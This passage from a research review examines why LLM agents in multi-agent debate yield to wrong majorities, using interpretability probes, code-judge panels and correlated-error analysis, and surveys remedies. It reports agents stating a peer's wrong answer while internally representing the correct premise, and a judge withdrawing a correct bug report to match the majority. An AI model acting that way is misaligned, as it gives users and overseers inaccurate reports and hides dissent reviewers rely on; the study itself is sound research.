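Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model instead. They used factual statements that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the bridge, the intermediate fact on which the answer depends, and no agent ever mentions it. The test has three steps:

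1. The agent completes the statement alone, and only agents that answer correctly continue.
2. Three scripted peers all complete it with the same wrong answer, such as Rome. This is the right answer for a landmark in Italy, so it has a different bridge.
3. The agent completes the statement again. Ni and Zou examine the model's internal state just before it writes the answer.

The researchers first tried to read the answer itself, using multiple-choice letters. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell each agent which letter to report, regardless of the agent's own answer. The method never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases, so they switched to the bridge.

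The models had to know both steps and the full statement, which left only 3 to 9% of the facts in the main collection. The capital-city example is also not typical, because three of the four models never yielded on such items. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of fact, such as a person's country of birth, for which the bridge is the city of birth.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

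A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer to show which word the model would write if it stopped there. It is less reliable at earlier layers, which may represent words differently from the last layer.

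The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how small changes in a layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. The two lenses differ by one matrix:

logit lens: scores = W · norm(h)

Jacobian lens: scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, norm rescales it, W converts it into scores for tokens, and J holds the average effects on the final layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state tends to make a model write at some point, even if it does not write them here.

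In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". Using the lens, they found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component with one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

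Ni and Zou counted a hit when a word for the bridge ranked among the top 100 tokens, from vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000. They compared it with a control bridge of the same kind, taken from an unrelated fact and absent from the transcript:

score = hit rate for the original bridge − hit rate for the control bridge

The control is necessary because a question about a country might make every country's name easier to find. A score of 0 means the original bridge was no easier to find than the unrelated one. The score averages over layers as well as agents, so a score of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of agents kept their view.

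### The bridge in agents that yielded

Ni and Zou fixed the layers and main hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. They also ran one variation that hid the agent's earlier answer by replacing it with "(answer submitted)", and another that removed that turn, so the agent answered for the first time after its peers. The table gives Jacobian lens scores for agents that adopted the wrong answer and for agents answering alone on a separate set of development questions.

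| Model | Answering alone | Yielded, earlier answer visible | Yielded, earlier answer hidden | Yielded, earlier answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

When the earlier answer is visible, a high score for the bridge, Spain, could come from the prompt, since the word "Madrid" may be enough to make the model represent Spain. When the answer is hidden or removed, the model has to get the bridge from the question. All four models still represented it, including Llama, which had shown almost no sign of it when its own answer was visible.

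The trace is often weak. If the bridge has to rank among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the scores with the answer visible fall to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. Qwen3.5-4B's high score of 0.85 also comes from only 54 cases, because it rarely yielded when its answer was visible.

The choice of lens matters less than the scores suggest. With the earlier answer visible, the logit lens scored at most 0.06 in every model. But when Ni and Zou compared ranks without a cutoff, the logit lens, like the Jacobian lens, ranked the original bridge above the control. In Gemma, it did so slightly more clearly than the Jacobian lens.

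### A belief, an unused fact or a trace

An agent that writes "Rome" while its internal state contains "Spain" might believe the answer is Madrid and say otherwise. It might work out the correct country without using it to answer. Or the lens might detect a trace of Spain that doesn't affect what the agent writes.

The scores do not establish what an agent believes, as Ni and Zou acknowledge. They measure how much an agent represents a premise of the correct answer, and an agent can represent a premise without drawing the conclusion. The agents that yielded also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer more than agents that had only seen that answer mentioned, although the difference was negligible for Llama. If having a readable bridge counted as believing it, some of these agents might believe two incompatible things.

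The evidence fits better with the agent computing a fact but not using it. Another control makes a simple association between the words of the question and the bridge a less likely explanation. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the peers' answer whatever they believed, the bridge scores fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.04 or less for the other models. The question was still in the prompt, so its wording alone was not enough to produce a high score. These agents were only following an order, so a low score does not mean that an agent was persuaded.

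A fact can be readable in a model's internal state and still have no influence on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, even though the lens used to read its internal state had found "Spanish" during that task too.

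Ni and Zou therefore ran what they describe as an exploratory causal test. They strengthened the original bridge in the internal state of agents that had yielded and checked whether the next token began the original answer. At the most effective strength, this happened in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, with margins of error that meet. Gemma recovered its answer in at most 4% of cases, no more than with an unrelated bridge, and Llama never did. Strengthening the original answer directly restored it in 66 to 98% of cases, so the method could change every model's output.

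In the Qwen models, the step from the bridge to the correct answer still works when the bridge is strong enough. The test strengthened the bridge without removing the trace already there, so it cannot show whether that trace had any effect. For Gemma and Llama, it remains possible that the trace had no influence. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collova, 2026) used the same lens on a single model that went along with false assumptions in questions, and also found it more useful for reading a model's state than for changing its behaviour.

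Another experiment suggests that a model under peer pressure may retain the correct answer less well than its premise. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) showed Llama-3.1-8B three peers arguing for the same wrong option. On 50 of the questions, they took the 100 internal features that the peers had changed most and reset them to their usual values without peers. The probability of the wrong option fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct one rose by only 3.5. Most of the difference went to the other wrong options. If the model had kept the correct answer intact, that option should have gained more, although resetting 100 features in one layer is a crude way to remove the peers' influence.

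Votes based on agents' internal states have not yet been more accurate than votes based on their written answers. Ni and Zou also ran free debates among three copies of each model and, for each agent, took the candidate answer that the lens ranked highest. After one exchange, votes over these answers were right 69 to 79% of the time, compared with 71 to 81% for votes over the written answers. Only Llama had enough agents to analyze separately that switched from a known correct answer to a peer's wrong one. Those 29 agents still represented their original bridge, with a score of 0.20.

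### What an agent sees of its own earlier answer

Hiding the agent's answer also changed how often it yielded:

| Model | Earlier answer visible | Hidden | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

The visible and hidden versions differ only in the text of the agent's first turn. Qwen3.5-4B looks highly resistant to a majority when it can see its earlier answer, but yields on nearly nine questions in ten when that answer is hidden. Part of the increase may come from copying, since the only completions of the statement left in the transcript are three identical wrong ones. Llama yielded less often when its answer was hidden, so seeing its own answer does not make every model more resistant.

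Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and had it choose again. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% when that choice was visible. With the choice visible and no advice, it never changed its answer.

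A model may also give extra weight to text that only appears to be its own. Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the three peers' wrong arguments either as part of a user's message or as the model's own previous messages. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 75.8% of its correct answers when the arguments were in the user's message and 97.8% when they appeared as its own. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 8.3% and 43.2%.

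*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) notes that standard debate prompts label which response is the agent's own. A developer who drops old answers to shorten the prompt could therefore make a correct minority far more likely to yield without changing the model. Yielding rates from tests that omit the agent's answer, such as Estornell and Liu's forced-majority test, also can't be compared directly with rates from ordinary debates. Resistance could only help Ni and Zou's agents because they all started out right, but keeping the answer in view may also make an agent that starts out wrong hold on to its mistake.

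### Does preference training cause the yielding?

Du and colleagues suggested that agents agree so readily because they were trained on instructions and human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce responses that people rate highly, and people may rate agreement highly. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation by comparing four base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that were trained further, including with RLHF.

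They showed each pair three peers in three formats, using questions that both versions answered confidently on their own. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the base model gave up correct answers at least as often as the trained one. The table shows two of the formats, with each version tested on all the questions it knew, so the two versions faced somewhat different questions.

| Model | Peers in a user's message: base | Trained | Peers as the model's own messages: base | Trained |
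|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

Base models yield without any training on human preferences, so that training cannot be the only cause. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that it partly protects against yielding. The results for Gemma fit that conclusion, but Mistral yielded more after training when the peers' arguments came in a user's message. The trained models had also learned to imitate example responses, so comparing them with base models does not isolate the effect of preference training.

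The same behaviour may have different causes in the base and trained versions. Each prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is (", so the model had to supply a letter next. After reading that all three peers chose A, a base model may write "A" because it seems the likely continuation of the text. Without those final words, the trained Llama's rate of yielding to peers in a user's message fell from 75.8% to 46.3%. A tendency to continue the text could explain why models yield before preference training. Later training could still make yielding more or less frequent, as the opposite changes in Mistral and Gemma suggest.

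## Seven judges of computer code: unanimity without higher accuracy

A unanimous final vote looks like strong evidence to anyone who did not see how the agents reached it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures how much seven models that judge computer programs come to agree through debate, and whether their verdicts become more accurate.

The judges came from seven providers: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. They judged 600 short programs that seven other models had written for two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In round 0, each judge called a program correct or incorrect without seeing any other verdict. In each of the three debate rounds that followed, it read the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each, without names and in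 random order, and then judged the program again. Shu decided which verdicts were right by running every program against the full set of tests for its exercise, and the judges never saw the results.

### Agreement after one exchange

Shu could follow 291 of the programs through all four rounds:

| Round | Unanimous votes | 4–3 votes | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
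| 0 | 39.5% | 10 | | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The first exchange accounted for 93% of the rise in unanimity. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The majority went from wrong to right on two programs and never from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The remaining errors became harder to spot. At round 0, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. By round 3, it was wrong about 22, and all 22 votes were unanimous.

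When judges changed their verdicts, they nearly always joined the majority. Shu examined the 323 programs that had a full set of verdicts after the first exchange. The judges changed 276 verdicts on these programs. Excluding six cases in which the other judges were tied, 96.3% of the changes matched the majority that the judge had just read. One judge correctly found a bug but then dropped its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

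Two repeat runs gave almost the same level of unanimity after one exchange. Unanimity also rose in a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous wrong answers increased from one to seven.

### The programs that dropped out

The 291 programs were easier to judge than the rest. Each judge had to put its verdict on the first line of its response. If Shu's software could not read one or more of the seven verdicts, Shu dropped the program from that round onward. Shu dropped 277 of the 600 programs in the first exchange alone.

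| At round 0 | 323 programs kept | 277 programs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| 4–3 vote | 3.7% | 31.1% |
| Majority right | 92.0% | 70.8% |

Comparing all 600 programs before debate with the 323 that remained afterwards would show unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, which overstates the increase by about 13 points. Shu avoids this by comparing the same 291 programs in every round. But the panel's vote on these programs was already right 92% of the time before debate, so debate had little room to improve it. The nearly flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what debate would have done for the disputed programs.

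Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. When Shu repeated the analysis without it, unanimity among the other six judges rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one exchange, so the result does not depend on Doubao's votes. But this check covers 298 programs, only seven more than before, probably because a program that dropped out in one round did not go on to the next. The bias toward easy programs therefore remains.

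### A second look without peers

To find out how much of the agreement came from the peers, Shu repeated the first exchange under three other conditions, each starting from the same round 0 verdicts. In the first, the judges saw nothing from their peers, and the prompt asked them to take a second careful look. In the second, they saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasoning. In the third, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications that had no specifics about the program. The comparison covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

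| What the judges saw | Programs with a unanimous vote | Share of full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0, before any second look | 121 (43.2%) | |
| Random verdicts | 219 (78.2%) | 69.0% |
| No peers | 234 (83.6%) | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasoning | 251 (89.6%) | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 263 (93.9%) | 100% |

The judges reached most of their agreement without communicating. Hao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o made most of its answer changes even with no peers, but Shu's result is more surprising because seven different models converged on the same verdicts.

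The judges' initial strictness may explain this. In a companion paper, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), Shu reports that the same seven models judged 3,241 programs, of which 80.4% were correct. Doubao rejected 52.6% of the programs and GPT-4o-mini 42.5%, while GLM-5-Turbo rejected only 10.5%. In the debate, Doubao and GPT-4o-mini changed about a quarter of their verdicts after the first exchange, and GLM-5-Turbo changed fewer than 1%. If the strict judges accepted correct programs when they reviewed them again, they would join the majority whether or not they knew its verdict.

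This also weakens the evidence from the direction of the changes. Judges with no peers changed about as many verdicts as judges in the full debate, and many of those changes must also have gone toward the majority for unanimity to rise as much as it did. The 96.3% figure therefore overstates the peers' influence.

The random verdicts do not clearly provide better evidence, even though 89.5% of changes followed the random majority. Shu gave each random verdict an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real ones. Six such verdicts produce a majority for "correct" in about 92% of cases and for "incorrect" in about 1%, with ties in the rest. Following the random majority therefore almost always meant changing from "incorrect" to "correct", which strict judges might have done anyway.

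Compared with seeing no peer verdicts, the judges voted unanimously 17 more times when they saw real verdicts and 15 fewer times when they saw random ones. Seeing verdicts therefore did affect the judges, though much less than the second look did.

Adding the reasoning produced 12 more unanimous votes, an increase of 4.3 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.7 to 8.1). The longer prompt could account for some of this increase. But the 400-character excerpts left little room for an argument about code, so longer ones might have persuaded more judges.

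### Replacing one vote

A developer can bring outside evidence into a panel by replacing one judge's vote with the result of a test. With seven judges, this can change the decision only when the vote is 4–3:

| Original vote | After one majority vote switches sides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 3 incorrect | 3 correct, 4 incorrect | changes |
| 5 correct, 2 incorrect | 4 correct, 3 incorrect | stays the same |

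Even a perfect test cannot overturn a mistaken 5–2 majority if it is added as only one more vote.

Shu tried this by replacing one judge's vote with a vote based on whether the program passed a fixed fifth of its tests. Doing this for each of the seven judges in turn on each of the 291 programs gives 2,037 substitutions. Before debate, eight substitutions changed the panel's decision, and all eight corrected an error. After the first exchange and in both later rounds, none changed the decision.

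The eight corrections involve two programs, each of which the test vote could correct by replacing any one of the four judges in the majority. Debate also corrected two programs. If they were the same two, debate had already made the corrections that the test vote could have made. After the first exchange, two 4–3 votes remained, but the test vote agreed with the majority on both. In rounds 2 and 3, no 4–3 votes remained, so the test vote could not have changed any decision.

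The companion paper gives a better estimate of how much such a vote can improve accuracy before debate. The judges split 4–3 on 525 of its 3,241 programs (16.2%). Replacing a randomly chosen judge with the test vote raised accuracy on those programs by 11.2 points, and raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%. Always replacing a judge in the majority raised overall accuracy to 85.6%.

One of the 4–3 votes concerned a program that counts the whole numbers with n digits that start or end with 1. For n above 1, the program correctly returned 18 × 10ⁿ⁻², since 10ⁿ⁻¹ numbers start with 1, 9 × 10ⁿ⁻² end with 1, and the 10ⁿ⁻² that do both should be counted only once. Four judges rejected the program, one of them because of its own mistaken derivation. The program passed the partial tests, which only compare outputs, and this reversed the decision.

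However, the partial tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and GLM-5-Turbo alone 87.2%, both better than any version of the panel's vote. The tests were a subset of those that defined a correct program, so they could miss a bug but could never reject a correct program, an advantage that another source of evidence might lack.

### Disagreement as a warning

A developer can use split votes to choose which decisions to check, even if nobody plans to replace a vote. In the larger set, the panel split 4–3 on 16% of the programs, and a reviewer who checked only those would find 199 of the panel's 569 errors (35%).

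If debate makes nearly every vote unanimous, the reviewer no longer has that list. A classifier meant to overturn mistaken votes has the same problem, because the final votes look alike whether the decision was right or wrong. The information is available only if someone has saved the round 0 verdicts.

On the 291 programs that Shu followed, however, debate removed a less useful warning of error than the headline result suggests. Before debate, the judges disagreed on 176 programs, which included 16 of the panel's 24 errors. A reviewer who picked 176 programs at random would have found about 60% of the errors, compared with 67% for one who checked the split votes. The majority was wrong only slightly more often on split votes (9.1%) than on unanimous ones (7.0%).

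Across all 600 programs, disagreement was a much better sign that the majority might be wrong. The majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others. The experiment shows clearly that debate removes disagreement, but it poorly measures how much useful warning is lost as a result, because the programs that dropped out included most of the close votes.

Unanimity is more useful when the judges never confer. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed committees from six open models to review 492 database queries. A committee accepted a query only if every member, voting separately, called it correct. Some models judging alone accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer, though they also rejected more of the correct ones. Each member gives the committee another chance to catch a mistake, but the committee loses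 that chance if members withdraw their objections after seeing the other votes.

Separate votes do not remove the risk entirely. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), two Qwen judges and one Gemma judge accepted 44.5%, 25.7% and 60.0% of a set of wrong programs. All three accepted the same 16.4% of the programs, compared with about 6.9% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

Debate can remove evidence as well as dissent. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of ethical questions and news and found that up to 72% of the facts most important to an issue disappeared.

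### Seven providers and about two votes

Models from different companies often make mistakes on the same items, so a panel of models from seven companies offers fewer than seven independent opinions. The effective number of votes estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel.

To calculate r, a researcher gives each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, finds the correlation between these marks for each pair of judges, and averages the correlations over all pairs. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20 of 100 programs. They would both be wrong on about four programs if their errors were independent, but on about ten if r were 0.4.

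For n judges, the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* gives an effective number, m, of

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven judges with a correlation of r = 0.4 count as 7 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.1, independent votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would count as only about 2.5.

In Shu's companion paper, the seven judges' blind verdicts had an average correlation of 0.28, which makes them equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. If the judges agreed on every program after debate, the correlation would be 1 and they would count as one vote.

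*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors had been independent.

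A vote among nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty between items explain only 7% of the gap. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and items that people agree on may still be hard for language models.

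Kohli also found that, before any debate, when all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, far more than the 0.02% expected if the models made errors independently.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. In Kohli's panel, the correlation averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

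Among the 71 models that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that coming from the same company raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, and that an extra standard deviation of accuracy in either model raised it by about 5.5 points. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

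A team of different models is more independent than a set of copies, but still far from independent, and the benefit of mixing depends on the task and on the alternative. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product data for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a different family helped more than using another prompt, but all 21 together were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared small models that made rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of questions, correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and from 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models.

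More capable models do not solve the problem, because the errors they still make tend to be shared. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this trend among 130 models after grouping them by performance and comparing only models from different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found it with much newer models, which had to pick the better of two responses on 400 items:

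| Panel | Average judge right | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models and the 5 open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from three companies but counted as only 1.4 votes. Their majority was still the most accurate in the table. The effective number of votes measures how much the judges' opinions overlap, so a panel of weak judges can score well on it by making many unrelated mistakes. Adding the small models to the three leading ones increased the number of independent votes but made the decision slightly less accurate.

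The effective number can also fail to reflect a useful change. When Shu added the test vote to the 3,241 blind judgments, the panel's accuracy rose, but the effective number stayed at about 2.6. The test vote mattered only on the 4–3 decisions, so its effect barely showed in an average over all the programs.

Models that share a mistake can outvote a correct minority before any debate begins. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models separately and took the most common answer to each. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote went against a correct model on about 14%.

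## Protecting a correct minority before, during and after debate

When a group outvotes a correct model, it discards a right answer it already had. Rescuing such answers is difficult because an outvoted agent is more often wrong than right, and the vote alone can't be used to tell which. The payoff prompt asked every agent to be accurate but gave them no new evidence, and locking in correct answers required the answer key. More recent remedies change the answers that enter the debate, what the agents read during it, or the final decision.

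### More varied answers at the start

Zhu and colleagues, who had earlier adapted Asch's experiment to text, propose two changes to debate in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. The first gives more answers a place in round 0:

1. The model answers the question ten times independently.
2. A program picks five of the ten responses one at a time, always taking one that adds a new answer if it can.
3. Five copies of the model debate from these responses in the usual way.

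Suppose the ten responses contain six As, three Bs and one C, and C is correct. Five responses picked at random would include C half the time, but the program always includes it.

The same step can hurt a correct majority. If A is correct, a random pick gives it three of the five places on average. The program instead has to give one place each to A, B and C. If it then gives the last two places to B, the debate starts with a majority for the wrong answer.

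Zhu and colleagues tested the method on two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The share of debates that began with at least one correct answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Making the model's output more random did not have this effect; Qwen often gave the same answer in different words, or in Chinese or Korean.

This remedy is compatible with the martingale result from Choi and colleagues, in which debate leaves the agents' average belief unchanged. That theorem describes what happens after the debate begins, so a better starting point can improve the result even if the agents only count answers.

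The proof that varied answers help assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success. The example in which A is correct shows how this assumption can fail. In ordinary debates, the variety of the round 0 answers explained less than 1% of the variation in the gain from debate (the correlation was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama).

### Confidence as a weight

The second change does break the martingale. Each agent states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the others take it into account. In the original counting model, every response adds one to the count for its answer. Here it adds its confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

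new belief = (count for the correct answer + confidence behind correct responses) ÷ (total count + total confidence)

In the earlier example, an agent starts with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.6. It then reads five responses, three correct and two wrong, which is the average result when each response is right 60% of the time.

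| Confidence of correct responses | Confidence of wrong responses | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that belief tends to move toward the truth if confident answers are more likely to be correct. Their proof applies to identical agents that all read one another. Under these conditions, belief in the correct answer is a submartingale, which means its expected next value is never below its current one.

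Weighting responses by confidence can also let a minority win. Two correct responses with a confidence of 0.9 each have a total weight of 1.8, while three wrong ones with a confidence of 0.5 each have a total of 1.5.

Poor calibration can make confidence scores useless or harmful. If every agent is equally overconfident, the weights cancel out and the agents are in effect just counting answers. GPT-4o came close to this in Hao and colleagues' experiment, where it was almost as confident when wrong as when right. With its average scores as weights, the belief in the example would rise only from 0.600 to 0.603. If wrong agents are more confident than right ones, belief drifts away from the truth, and the debate does worse than one without confidence scores.

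For confidence to help a correct minority, the agents that are right must also be more confident than the agents that are wrong on the same question. A model may be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, while copies of it that answer a given question correctly are no more confident than copies that get it wrong. Its confidence would then correlate with accuracy across a whole test but give a correct minority no advantage.

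Zhu and colleagues trained the models to state more accurate confidence. They first had each model imitate scores based on how often it gave the same answer over repeated attempts. This may reinforce the majority, because a common mistake also gets a high score. They then used reinforcement learning to reward high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones. On a set of hard questions, the probability that a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama (chance is 50%). These figures compare answers across different questions, so they do not show how well confidence separates the two sides of one debate.

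A further round of training taught the agents to use one another's confidence. Some agents learned to skip the discussion and give only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical".

The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Vote after plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
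| Varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both changes beat the vote before debate on average, while plain debate did not. A control suggests that confidence helped beyond the effect of the extra training. Agents that started with varied answers and learned to pick the best one, but had no confidence scores, averaged 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama, lower than the versions that combined a varied start with confidence.

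The varied start is less convincing on its own. It scored about two points below the vote on the full MMLU benchmark with both models. It also draws ten answers per question, while the vote in the table uses five, so a vote over all ten would have been a fairer comparison. The confidence method needs training on questions with known answers, and the experiments took about 1,500 hours of computing on A100 processors in total.

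The confidence method does not seem to keep agents from correcting wrong answers. When trained and untrained Qwen agents started from the same round 0 answers, the trained ones corrected more of their wrong answers and kept more of their right ones. This comparison covers all agents, so it does not give separate rates for correct and mistaken minorities.

### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

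A simpler remedy changes only the debate prompt and requires no training or extra calls to the model. The standard prompt shows an agent its "most recent opinion" and then the opinions of "other agents". In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi and colleagues removed these labels and listed all the responses in random order, so that the agent could not easily tell which one it had written.

They explain the effect with another version of the counting model, in which an agent's own response and a peer's can carry different weights. Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for its own answer and 2 for a peer's. If its own response adds 1 and the peer's adds 4, the agent adopts the peer's answer with probability (2 + 4) ÷ 10, or 60%. If each adds 1, the probability falls to 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%.

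When two copies of one model disagree, neither is more likely to be right on average. An agent that ignored who wrote what should therefore keep its own answer about as often as it adopts its peer's. Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents, each of which read one peer. The table shows the results for the medical questions from MMLU:

| Model | Adopted peer's answer, labels shown | Kept own answer, labels shown | Adopted peer's answer, labels hidden | Kept own answer, labels hidden |
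|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |

Four of the five models favoured the peer's answer when the labels were visible. Hiding the labels brought three of them close to an even split. The labels moved agents toward their peers in 18 of 20 comparisons across all four benchmarks.

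Hiding the labels also reduced beneficial corrections, but by less than it reduced harmful changes. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which correct agents became wrong after reading a wrong peer fell by 64.3%. The rate at which wrong agents became correct after reading a correct peer fell by 14.9%. These reductions are relative, so if both rates had started at 80%, for example, they would have fallen to about 29% and 68%.

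This is consistent with Ni and Zou's finding that some models yielded far more often when their own answer was hidden, because their experiment removed the answer from the prompt, while here only the label is missing.

In the main test, each agent reads only one peer, so there is no majority. Removing names does not hide how many responses support each answer. If the agent in the example faces four peers with the same answer, and every response adds 1, it will adopt their answer with probability (2 + 4) ÷ 10, or 60%, even without labels. In a test of Qwen2.5-7B with four peers that disagreed with the agent, the labels had less effect than with one peer.

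Hiding labels could also remove useful information about expertise. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, hiding the labels reduced agreement with a "doctor" and with a general "assistant" by a third in both cases. But the doctor was only the same model with a different prompt and was no more accurate than the assistant, so this test could not show what happens when one agent is an expert.

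### Deciding which agents read one another

In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu and colleagues address the majority more directly by controlling which peers each agent reads. Their system, DEAR, adds two small neural networks to the debate and leaves the language models unchanged. After each round, it takes these steps:

1. A program converts each agent's reasoning and conclusion into embeddings and measures how similar every pair of agents is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
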